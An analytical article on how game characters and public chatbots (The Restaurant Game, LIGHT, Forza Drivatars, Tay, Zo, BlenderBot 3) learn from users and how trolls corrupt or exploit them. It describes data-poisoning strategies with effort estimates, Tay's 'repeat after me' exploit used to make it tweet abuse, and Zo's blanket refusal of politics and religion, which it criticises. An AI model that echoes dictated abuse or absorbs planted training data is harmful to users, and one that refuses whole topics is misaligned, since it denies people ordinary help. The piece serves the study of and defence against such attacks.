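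Orkin and Roy then discarded every game with a likelihood of 0.04 or less, which removed about 35% of the whole collection. The table shows how this cut-off sorted the test games. It omits 51 games that the raters placed exactly in the middle.

| | Raters judged typical | Raters judged atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 99 | 32 |
| Discarded | 33 | 85 |

The filter kept 75% of the typical games and removed 73% of the atypical ones. This cut the share of atypical games in the table from 47% to 24%. These figures may slightly overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers seem to have picked 0.04 by looking at a plot of the same 300 games.

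### Whether odd behaviour washes out

Orkin and Roy acknowledged that many players broke with convention but wrote that "their aberrant interactions wash away statistically" among the larger number of ordinary examples. Raters judged 117 of the 300 test games, or 39%, to be atypical. Odd play could still be outweighed because it took many different forms, while ordinary customers mostly did the same few things.

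The best support for the claim is a graph of what waitresses did in the filtered games. It shows them clearing tables, handing out menus, serving food and collecting payment, much as a real waitress would. This graph depended on filtering as well as averaging. The researchers first applied the cut-off, then kept only the transitions from one action to the next that occurred in more than 6.5% of the remaining games, which removed about 98% of the transitions. When they graphed every action from 5,000 games without these steps, the result was too dense for them to tell easily whether it showed normal restaurant behaviour.

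The 6.5% threshold also allows an estimate of the effort a deliberate campaign would need. About 3,250 of 5,000 games pass the cut-off. To get a particular transition onto the graph, such as looking at the menu and then grabbing the register, pranksters would need to add about 226 games containing it, assuming that no earlier game did and that all of theirs passed the cut-off. That would take one person nearly 38 hours of play, or a group of fifty less than an hour.

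Passing the cut-off might not be difficult, because words count for three times as much as actions. Suppose a thief chats like an ordinary customer and the conversation scores 0.06. Even if the actions scored zero, the total would be 0.75 × 0.06, or 0.045, and the game would still pass. The system did catch a customer who ate and behaved normally but talked about leaving without paying and taking the waitress home. The actions scored above 0.09, but the conversation pulled the total below 0.03.

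The model missed some pranks because each step was normal. In one game, the waitress and customer worked together to fill the restaurant with pie and beer. A rater gave the game 2 out of 7, but the model did not give it a low score. Serving one dish after another is common, and the model uses only the last few steps, so it cannot detect that the waitress has done the same thing 40 times. It also groups similar dishes as "food", which hides that they are all pie. The model can miss omissions too. When a customer refuses service and walks out, every action taken may be typical, and the model has no record of the dinner that should have happened.

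### The fruit bowl

The filter could also remove behavior worth learning, because frequency alone does little to distinguish inventive play from disruptive play such as stealing the cash register. A bowl of fruit stood at the back of the restaurant's kitchen as decoration, and waitresses seldom touched it. A few offered the fruit to the customer as a gift from the house, and one customer complimented the bananas. Another player carried the bowl to the bar and used the blender to make a margarita. Orkin and Roy valued these moments because a scriptwriter would be unlikely to think of them.

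They kept such rare actions in the full model and left them out of the simplified graph. When a waitress does pick up the fruit, the model can predict that she will put it on a table, which happened 63% of the time, and can draw on 37 recorded conversations for dialogue.

This makes the character more flexible, but it also weakens the statistical protection, because only the games that reached the same situation count. Suppose waitresses picked up the bowl in 40 games and put it on a table in 25 of them. If pranksters add 60 games in which the waitress drops it on the floor, the floor becomes the most likely destination, at 60%. In a collection of 5,000 games, those 60 are only about 1% and would have almost no effect on how the character hands out menus, but they would be enough to make it usually drop the bowl.

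The working character that Orkin and Roy later built relied even less on averages. *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game* explains that the character imitates one player's recorded game at a time. If the person it is serving departs from the recording, it switches to another recorded game with a similar recent history. Programs called critics also make it switch when its next action would be impossible or statistically unlikely.

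With this design, the character can perform even a rare prank if it is in the recording the character is following and the critics let it through. The critics should stop a waitress from grabbing the register out of nowhere, but they might miss the pie-and-beer game, since its steps were all likely ones. An earlier paper on the same character, *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay*, reports that the character's behaviour kept the local coherence of human interaction. Local coherence means that each moment follows sensibly from the last, so a well-acted robbery would have it too.

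### LIGHT's acting score

The fantasy game LIGHT was designed to reward good play as it happened. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook's AI researchers opened the game to the public and advertised it online. The game gives a human player and a dialogue model a character each, such as a thief and a priest, and describes where they meet. Each then sends six messages in character. Over 13,000 people had played by the time the researchers froze the data.

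The researchers retrained the models in rounds. The first-round models learned only from conversations between paid workers. The second round added 50,982 examples from players, and the third added another 180,010. Each example paired the conversation so far with the player's next message, which the model learned to treat as the correct reply. The researchers did not use the models' own messages as correct replies, because they assumed that an engaged person answers well even when the model has just said something foolish.

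To keep players engaged, the game awarded stars for acting. A model ranked the player's message against a large set of messages from the training data by how well each fitted the setting, the character and the conversation so far. A message in the top 100 earned four stars, one in the top 1,000 earned three, one in the top 2,000 earned two, and any other earned one. The stars counted towards a leaderboard and badges, and the researchers could add them up afterwards to judge the quality of a whole conversation.

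This is example-level filtering that is also part of the fun of the game. It should discourage people who type gibberish, since they will earn only one star at a time. However, the score measures how predictable a message is in its context, not whether it is a good example to learn from. A thief's threat may fit the scene perfectly and so score well. The stars also appear after every message, so a saboteur could see immediately which kinds of bad message earn high scores.

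Other safeguards limited what a corrupted model could do. The models that players talked to chose their replies from a fixed list, which the researchers had vetted for offensive language, so a player could not teach them a new insult. The researchers also trained models that write their own replies, but tested them without players. Vetting each reply on its own cannot rule out replies that are offensive only in context. "Yes, I would enjoy that" is harmless by itself but may be a dreadful answer to a particular question, and the model learns from players which reply to choose.

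A safety classifier also checked messages from both sides. It came from an earlier project in which people deliberately tried to get offensive messages past such a classifier. Shuster and colleagues do not report how many offensive messages it caught or missed in the game.

The fantasy setting made it harder to decide what counted as bad input. Shuster and colleagues point out that a thief who says he plans to steal your money is much less offensive than a digital assistant that says the same. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the paid workers had, "kiss" 6.1 times as often, and "ur" 93 times as often. Such messages are reasonable in a game that people play for excitement, but they could be poor training data for an assistant.

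### Why the lowest-scored conversations still helped

Retraining improved the models. Shuster and colleagues tested whether a model could pick a player's real next message out of 20 possibilities, where random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. On conversations from the public game, accuracy rose from 81.6% in the first round to 87.6% in the third. Adding data from players also raised the share of players who went on to another conversation by about 1.3 percentage points.

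To find out whether the stars identified useful data, the researchers sorted the conversations by total score, took 10,000 examples from each level and trained a separate model on each batch, together with the paid workers' conversations. The higher the score of the batch, the more accurate the model. They then tried discarding the worst conversations from the full collection, and accuracy fell:

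| Player conversations used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 87.06% |
| Without those scoring below 6 | 86.69% |
| Without those scoring below 9 | 85.38% |

The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they may seem. The first compared batches of equal size, so only quality varied. In the second, removing low-scored conversations also reduced the amount of training data, and keeping mediocre conversations was evidently better than removing them.

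Every message earned at least one star, so a player who finished all six could not score less than 6. The 4% of conversations that scored lower were unfinished. They probably came mostly from people who got bored or had to leave, and the few messages they did write may have been good. About another 12% scored exactly 6, meaning that every message got the minimum. Some of those players may have been typing nonsense, but a scorer trained on paid workers' prose could also have given low scores to people who wrote in slang.

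None of this tests deliberate sabotage, because nobody planted any or counted the trolls among the 13,000 players. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, careless input did less harm than deliberately false input, so a model that works despite careless input may not work despite sabotage. Raw human messages also harmed BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot from the same company.

The accuracy figures would also have been slow to reveal an attack. The researchers built their test sets only from complete conversations in which the player had scored at least 9 stars. This favors high-scored training data, which makes it more impressive that low-scored data helped at all, but it also means the test measures how well a model predicts cooperative players. If trolls had taught the model to give a nasty reply to some unusual remark, accuracy would have fallen only if cooperative players made similar remarks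 in the test. A saboteur who earned plenty of stars would also have passed the filter, and their conversations might have ended up in the test set.

### Did Drivatars learn to ram?

In Microsoft's Forza racing games, bad behaviour by players became a commercial problem. The series has called its computer-controlled drivers Drivatars since 2005. In 2013, with *Forza Motorsport 5*, the developer Turn 10 Studios began gathering driving data from every connected console. According to an official 2014 Xbox Wire article on *Forza Horizon 2*, a Drivatar learns a style from its owner rather than replaying anyone's laps, and the system also studies the whole population of players. The Drivatar appears in friends' races even when its owner is offline.

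Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, so a user's tastes affected its behavior only when that user was in the room. Forza's Drivatars also keep players' driving styles separate, but they could carry one player's habits into other people's games. If one player in ten rams other cars, and a race has 11 Drivatars copied from random players, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them learned from a player who rams. Averaging all the players into a single style would have diluted the ramming, but also removed the variety the feature was meant to provide.

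Turn 10 expected some players to misbehave. Dan Greenawalt, the game's director, says in ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* that the system was not allowed to record people driving backwards or spinning in circles. Brian Ekberg, the community manager, told Siliconera the same about driving against traffic. These rules are easy to apply because a program can detect which way a car is facing. Ramming is harder to exclude because a driver who hits another car on a bend may have braked too late or may have used the other car as a cushion to get round faster, and the two look alike in the data.

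Greenawalt denied in 2013 that Turn 10 had trained Drivatars to run into people. He said the usual cause was a player cutting in front of one and then braking. That could well explain many collisions, but the system he described in another interview, quoted in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 interview*, could also learn to shove from players. He said it did not need to understand a manoeuvre to learn it. If 300,000 players out of a million braked suddenly in front of a rival, it would learn that people do this.

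The company later came closer to admitting it. Xbox Wire mentioned that some Drivatars might bounce off your car in tight turns, and presented this as part of their realism. For *Forza Horizon 2*, an off-road game, the system focused particularly on how aggressive each player was. Turn 10 then carried the data from both games into *Forza Motorsport 6*, so players met Drivatars with habits learned in the earlier games. In Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*, Greenawalt said a new option would stop them from driving "like jerks".

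According to Forza Support's *Difficulty Assists and Drivatars*, the "Limit Aggression" option stopped Drivatars from blocking or sideswiping. With it off, they behaved "as they've learned". The option restricted Drivatars' behavior during a race without changing what they had learned, so Turn 10 did not have to decide whose data was bad. Players who enjoyed rough racing could leave the option off.

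In July 2023, the creative director Chris Esaki explained why the next *Forza Motorsport* would no longer copy players. GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* (2023) quotes him saying that "if you're crashing into other cars, that'll come through into the game". He said the team had "ripped it all out".

The developer itself says Drivatars learned dangerous driving from players. But it has not published a measurement, such as how often Drivatars hit other cars with and without the data from rough drivers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the ramming came from players' data.

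Most of those players were probably not trying to corrupt anything. In GamesRadar's *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird*, Bill Giese of Turn 10 says that people playing the career mode want to win and will bounce off or drive straight into whoever is in the way. According to GamerMatters, earlier games had few penalties for this. A player who rams a computer-controlled car to gain a place is playing within the rules. The recordings were accurate, but Turn 10 wanted opponents who drove better than its customers.

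### Collisions after the copying stopped

The new Drivatars kept players' names and cars but learned to drive from practice. Esaki (2023) wrote in *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive* that the computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line, and that the team had needed to reduce aggressive driving. Because the new Drivatars learned from practice, players could no longer teach them to ram, but the game also lost the feature's original attraction of racing against something that drove like your friends.

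Drivatars continued to have collisions. Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) explains that in traffic they often left their practised line to look for another, and could then hit other cars or run off the track. The developer's remedy was to train them on several lines through each track. Training a driver only to be fast does not necessarily teach it to be considerate. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy*, about a rival company's racing program that also learned by trial and error, treats sportsmanship as something the program had to learn in addition to speed.

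Drivatars crashed into people even without copying anyone, so a crash by an older one is weak evidence that it had copied a player who rammed others. This makes a recent case hard to judge. Within a week of the launch of *Forza Horizon 6* in May 2026, players were sharing clips of a Drivatar named "bowie knife99" that kept ramming them. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* reported that some had set out to take revenge on it.

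80 Level's *Aggressive NPC Driver Terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 Players* described the NPC as mimicking real players' driving and noted that nobody had identified the person behind it. But an unsigned article, Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System*, says that the game's Drivatars use only players' names and liveries and learn nothing from their driving. The second account fits the 2023 change better, although a different studio, Playground Games, makes the *Horizon* series. If it is right, the player whose name the NPC carries may not drive aggressively.

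Playground does not appear to have said where the behaviour came from. In a statement in Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026), it promised to investigate complaints that Drivatars were sometimes too fast to compete with. According to PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, a later update adjusted the difficulty and fixed a problem with how Drivatars behaved at the start of a race.

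## Tay: a public chatbot turned abusive within a day

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it praised Hitler and wished feminists dead. Tay is probably the best-known example of the public corrupting a machine that learns. As with Forza's Drivatars, people could easily see the bad behaviour but not its cause. Microsoft has never explained how Tay learned, or whether it learned anything from its users in that time.

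### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the manner of a teenage girl. *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (IEEE Spectrum, 2019) reports that engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tay gained over 50,000 followers within a day and tweeted more than 96,000 times in 16 hours, or about 100 times a minute.

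In an early tweet, Tay told a user that "humans are super cool". In later tweets, it said that it hated everybody and that Hitler was right. Rivas and colleagues write that the change took minutes, but the timestamps on the tweets they reproduce are more than 12 hours apart.

AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) describes posts ranging from support for Nazis to sexual comments and insults aimed at women and black people. Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, so most of what survives is screenshots, which people shared because they were shocking. A hundred such screenshots would be about 0.1% of Tay's output, so they don't show how often it was offensive. Some may also be fake, as a Gizmodo reporter quoted by Mind Matters (2018) warned at the time.

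A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. The bot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" in the feeds of more than 200,000 people. Microsoft then took it down permanently.

### What users did

The fullest timeline comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board, /pol/, began at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours the board's users baited Tay more or less at random and showed no sign of understanding how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that if someone typed "repeat after me", Tay would tweet whatever they sent next. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

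BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduces an exchange in which a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then used "repeat after me", and Tay made the remark.

Users also abused a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. When someone sent a picture of Hitler, it captioned his face as it would anyone else's. Rivas and colleagues mention a Nazi leader captioned "swag alert", which was offensive only because of the photograph the user chose.

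In its first statement, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The evidence supports loose coordination. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared the trick, and others joined in when they saw the results. Nobody has established how many people took part or whether anyone directed them.

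The users who attacked Tay did not need much coordination. One person acting alone could make it tweet a slur, so sharing the trick only increased the number of people doing it. In the ESP Game, by contrast, a false label required two colluders to be paired with each other.

### Echoes, and replies that nobody dictated

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argues in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay had not learned to be offensive. He says he analysed tens of thousands of its tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated by users, but he gave no count and published only a small sample that he described as non-random. A Verge article preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed, but that some of the stranger ones were not.

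Most of the notorious tweets were probably echoes of what users had written, though nobody outside Microsoft can give a reliable proportion. A system can echo users without learning from them. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes one example, a 2015 Coca-Cola campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. Gawker set up an account that fed it passages from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account republished several of them.

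Tay also produced offensive replies that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it said "It was made up". It sent a crude line about Taylor Swift and rape to a reporter for MIT Technology Review who had mentioned the singer in a tweet to another user.

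IEEE Spectrum cites only the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had internalised the trolls' language. But the reply has at least two other possible explanations. It may have come from the data Microsoft used before launch. IBM's Watson picked up profanity without anyone attacking it, after a researcher fed it the slang website Urban Dictionary. Tay may also have combined related words clumsily. Thomas pointed out that the same sentence pattern could have produced a harmless reply about Gervais learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, and few people would have noticed anything wrong.

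"It was made up" is similarly ambiguous. It is a natural answer to a question about a rumour or the plot of a film, and a program that doesn't understand the question could easily pick it.

### Whether Tay learned from its users

Microsoft advertised Tay as a learner. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the rest of the sentence, which says this was so the experience could be "more personalized for you". That could mean Tay remembered things about each user separately, in which case a troll would have spoiled only their own conversations. In a news report quoted by flyingpenguin, a Microsoft spokeswoman said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", which could mean Microsoft was only saving the conversations for later research.

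Rivas and colleagues give the usual account, in which Tay added every conversation to a database and retrained itself each time, and phrases that users dictated became part of its vocabulary. They rely on earlier publications and offer no first-hand evidence.

Thomas at first wrote much the same. He then searched for cases in which Tay had later reused dictated text, found none, and withdrew the claim. This seems to be the most direct published check, but it is weak evidence because he could search only the tweets that were still visible, and Tay also sent private messages.

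The argument that Tay did not learn its abuse from users also has gaps. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that the repeat command was a leftover rule from ALICE, a free chatbot whose replies are mostly hand-written. When he tried ALICE's standard version online, it answered "repeat after me" with three dots and repeated text only after "repeat this", so it matches Tay only loosely. Ottenheimer cited these posts as scientific proof, but Thomas had said he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

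An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, said that it was a search engine and not AI. Even if that is true, Tay could still have learned from its users, because a program that answers by searching a collection of old remarks learns from its users if their remarks are added to the collection.

A smaller case from 2014 shows what good evidence that players changed a bot's behavior might look like. Anthony Garvan's online game *Bot or Not?* asked players to guess whether their conversation partner was human. The bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tested it by typing "Hi!", and the bot answered with a racial slur. According to NDTV, he found that a handful of people had worked out how the bot learned and spammed it with racist messages. Garvan had not provoked the bot or asked it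 to repeat anything, so other players had clearly changed what it said to him.

Nobody has published an example like that for Tay. It also contradicted itself, tweeting that feminists should burn in hell and telling another user "i love feminism now" on the same day. This fits better with a program repeating or reacting to each user than with one that had acquired a view, although a model trained on both kinds of message could also contradict itself.

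Microsoft could resolve most of this uncertainty, but it has not published Tay's logs, the number of offensive posts or the share of them that users dictated. It also has not said whether one user's messages could change the replies another user received.

### Why people still call it data poisoning

Security catalogues treat Tay as an established case of poisoning. The Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, which collects attacks on machine learning, lists it as "Tay Poisoning". PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* uses the same name, identifies 4chan users as the attackers, and says Tay's machine learning let its conversations influence it directly. A Canadian open textbook, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, uses Tay to introduce poisoning attacks to students.

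On the public evidence, people abused a feature that let them dictate Tay's tweets, while poisoning is possible but unproven. The poisoning label is understandable because Microsoft said that Tay learned from conversation, and Tay became abusive after people sent it abuse. But NIST reserves the term for attacks on training. The dictated tweets qualify only if Tay also stored the text and used it again. Some of the other replies might qualify if they came from what users had typed that day rather than from the original training data.

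The difference matters for preventing similar incidents. Careful filtering of the training data would not have stopped any of the dictated tweets, but removing the repeat command would have stopped them all. If users had poisoned the model, removing the command would not have repaired it.

### Microsoft's defences

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", conducted user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said it had prepared for many types of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the oversight was or give any results from the tests.

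Outsiders could see some of the filtering. Tay gave stock replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world, and about Eric Garner, a black man killed by New York police. It also declined to make the antisemitic remark that a user later dictated. But Spokane Public Radio noted that chatbots usually have a list of words they must not repeat, such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such list.

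The filters therefore seem to have covered certain topics when Tay composed a reply, but not text that it copied. Checking every outgoing tweet would have caught the cruder copied messages, but probably not "It was made up", which is offensive only as an answer to that question.

The user studies may have given false reassurance. Lee says the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which is a different aim from finding out what a hostile crowd could make Tay do. Volunteers in a company's study also have little reason to embarrass the company and no audience for doing so.

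Microsoft also drew confidence from Xiaoice, a similar chatbot it had launched in China in 2014. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it, and that its success had led the company to wonder whether such a program would be as captivating in a different culture. But Xiaoice's record was a poor guide to Tay's risks. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a *New York Times* report that people often turned to Xiaoice on their phones after a broken heart or a lost job. Others see a vile reply from a private chat only if the user shares it, whereas Tay posted its replies on Twitter under Microsoft's name.

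### Was the failure foreseeable?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Microsoft should have expected trouble even if it could not have predicted this attack. Their argument covers all learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers test ordinary software and then release a fixed version, so they can usually trace an error to the code. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers may not understand why it behaves as it does. They therefore cannot be confident about what it will do in public, and their ignorance does not excuse them. The three had warned of this in papers since 2008.

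They conclude that developers should control the environment in which such software first learns, be open about what they do not know, and test it for longer than other software before releasing it to the public. They also want outside review, similar to that done by the boards that approve university experiments on people.

Microsoft shut Tay down quickly, but Miller and colleagues say it is unclear how closely anyone was watching the chatbot, or whether the company was reacting to the tweets or to the outcry about them. If people had checked Tay's tweets before they were posted, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones, and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding.

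That would have been expensive but possible. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per tweet, 100 tweets a minute would require about 17 people working at once. Replies would also have arrived more slowly, which matters for a chatbot that people use for fun.

Lee offered a different defence in his statement. He wrote that Microsoft would try to limit technical exploits, but that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that improving AI requires testing it with many people, often in public. This is a fair point about subtle misuse, but it is less convincing about a command that let strangers dictate what a company's chatbot said, especially since Coca-Cola had suffered the same embarrassment a year earlier.

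But the repeat command is also an awkward example for Miller and colleagues, because anyone who knew about it could have predicted exactly what it would do. If it caused most of the damage, as seems likely, Tay's failure was even easier to foresee than they claim, but it had little to do with the unpredictability of learning software. Thomas blamed ordinary quality control, which should have found and removed the command.

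### The cost of Zo's caution

In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor called Zo. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about contentious subjects, including politics and religion. If a user persisted, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots* (Wheelwright, 2017) reports that Microsoft's Xuedong Huang told a conference in March 2017 that the company had not done "a super, super good job" with Tay and was doing much better with Zo. He seems to have offered no measurements, but Zo stayed in service until 2019 and had no public collapse like Tay's.

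Blocking a topic is a blunt defence because it ignores what the user wants to say about it. Someone who mentions being bullied at school for their religion gets the same refusal as someone who wants to insult that religion. This is a serious problem for a chatbot designed as a companion for young people, and it mostly affects those for whom these subjects are part of everyday life.

Zo's caution did not always work. The chatbot told one reporter that the Quran was violent. A rule that reacts to sensitive words in a user's message can still let through such a remark when the message contains none of those words.

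### Cleverbot and Mitsuku

Two older chatbots learned from the public in opposite ways. Cleverbot, created by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, replies with things that people have typed to it before. If a user writes "How was your day?", it searches earlier conversations for the same or a similar line and reuses what a person said next. Because people wrote these lines, its replies often say that it is human.

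With this method, the system may later use anything a user types as a reply to a stranger, so an insult can come back even if nobody told the system to repeat it. The main protection is a large number of other people's answers to the same remark. This protection is weak in rare situations, as with the fruit bowl in *The Restaurant Game*, because a single abusive answer may be the only one available.

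A chatbot that learns abuse from its users may become less abusive over time, but slowly. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot became casually racist within a day or two of going live, largely because of one vitriolic user. The developer left it running to see whether it would recover. Months later it was much less racist but still occasionally said something offensive.

Steve Worswick wrote most of the chatbot Mitsuku's replies by hand, as rules. Users could teach it new facts, but Worswick reviewed them before deciding which ones to keep. This kind of review works well against obvious jokes, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese, but a reviewer in a hurry may accept a plausible falsehood on an unfamiliar subject.

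Reviewing what a chatbot learns takes far less work than reviewing everything it says. Suppose Tay had received 100 messages a minute and one in 100 had tried to teach it something. One person, spending 20 seconds on each, could have reviewed the day's 1,440 proposed facts in eight hours. But Worswick's method would not have prevented the tweets that users dictated, because Tay could repeat a sentence without storing it. A company would also need to check outgoing messages.

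Reviewing by hand also becomes impractical when a system learns from the wording of whole conversations instead of separate facts. Meta's BlenderBot 3 later used software for much of the sorting and learned from its conversations in batches.

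## BlenderBot 3: learning from helpful users and ignoring trolls

Meta put BlenderBot 3 online on 5 August 2022 to collect conversations for training later versions. It then published the conversations, the users' feedback and the results of training on both. Readers can therefore trace bad input from the chat window into the next version of the model, which nobody outside Microsoft can do for Tay.

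*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store notes on what a user had told it. Adults in the United States could chat with it on a public web page and give any reply a thumbs up or down. A thumbs down opened a list of reasons, such as off topic, nonsensical or rude. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

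A safety classifier and a keyword list checked each user message and each of the bot's draft replies. If either check flagged a message or draft, the bot changed the subject. Meta advertised the system as learning continually, but according to a footnote in the technical report, the model was trained in large batches and did not update online.

### The first weekend

Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Futurism wrote that the bot had learned to be racist over a weekend, but the model had not changed, so it cannot have learned this from that weekend's users. The remarks must have come from its earlier training, web pages it had found or the conversation it was having at the time.

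Meta answered the criticism in a note added to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). The company had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. The true share was probably much higher, because only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, and someone who has goaded a chatbot into saying something vile has little reason to report it. Paid reviewers later judged 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate, about ten times the share users flagged.

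### Who was talking to the bot

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. It classes a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. By this measure, about 30% of participants tried to trick the bot or sent it toxic messages.

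That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. The adversarial share of conversations is 26% with a cut-off of 5%, 42% at 2%, and 47% at 1%. An average conversation had 23 messages, so even at 5%, a slightly shorter conversation counts as adversarial if one message is flagged. The 30% therefore includes people who swore once as well as people who spent an hour trying to break the bot.

Xu and colleagues then paid reviewers to judge a sample of about 13,000 messages from both sides. Three reviewers read each message, and the majority decided.

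| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot messages judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The bot behaved better than the people did, even in adversarial conversations. Standard conversations contained far more messages in total, so these rates imply that they supplied slightly more than half of all the bad human messages. Most of those were ordinary failures, such as ignoring what the bot had just said. About two-thirds of the inappropriate messages came from adversarial conversations. Removing every troll would therefore have eliminated most of the inappropriate messages but left most of the bad messages in the data.

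The share of hostile users also depended on publicity. Xu and colleagues report that a small advertising trial before the launch attracted much less abuse. After the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and its chief executive. The researchers contrast the chatbot with the fantasy game LIGHT, where most players behaved well while playing characters to earn points.

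### Hostile users often gave honest feedback

A person who insults a chatbot may still press the right feedback button afterwards. To find out how often this happened, Xu and colleagues had reviewers judge replies that users had already reacted to. The table shows the percentage that the reviewers considered good.

| User's reaction to the reply | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
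|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

For every kind of reaction, the replies that hostile users liked were better than average and the ones they disliked were worse. If most of these users had voted backwards, the pattern would have been the opposite. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine.

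Feedback from adversarial users was somewhat less informative, though. A like from a standard user raised the chance that a reply was good by seven percentage points, compared with four for a like from an adversarial user. The largest difference was in complaints about inappropriate replies, which lowered the chance by 41 points in standard conversations and by 27 in adversarial ones. These figures are averages, so a minority of users could still have liked bad replies and disliked good ones.

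One possible reason users voted honestly is that a misleading thumbs up gives a prankster nothing funny to share, unlike an outrageous reply from the chatbot. Someone who wanted to harm the next version of the chatbot would have a reason to vote falsely, but such people may have been rare.

In an earlier check by Shuster and colleagues, reviewers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes but only 70% of their likes. The lower figure for likes may partly reflect the scoring method, which counted a reply as disliked if any of three reviewers disliked it. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of good replies, at least one of the three would object to 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), so the reviewers would agree with only 73% of likes even if users had liked only good replies.

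### Artificial trolls

Real conversations do not show who meant to mislead. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem in SafetyMix, their test with simulated trolls. Contributors supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe. Half of them are helpers, who always label correctly. The other half are trolls of one of six kinds:

- standard trolls reverse 80% of their labels
- master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to judge, such as insults without swear words
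- lazy trolls often label at random
- safe trolls mark everything as safe
- unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe
- gaslight trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to judge, and mark them all as safe

Each training set contained only 200 messages, about ten from each of 20 contributors. The researchers kept the sets small because more data would have made the task too easy. They tested the trained classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

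The main filters all start by dividing the training messages into several groups. The system trains a classifier on all but one group, then uses it to predict the labels in the group left out. It repeats this for every group, so each message gets a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on that message's label. A label is suspect if it differs from the prediction.

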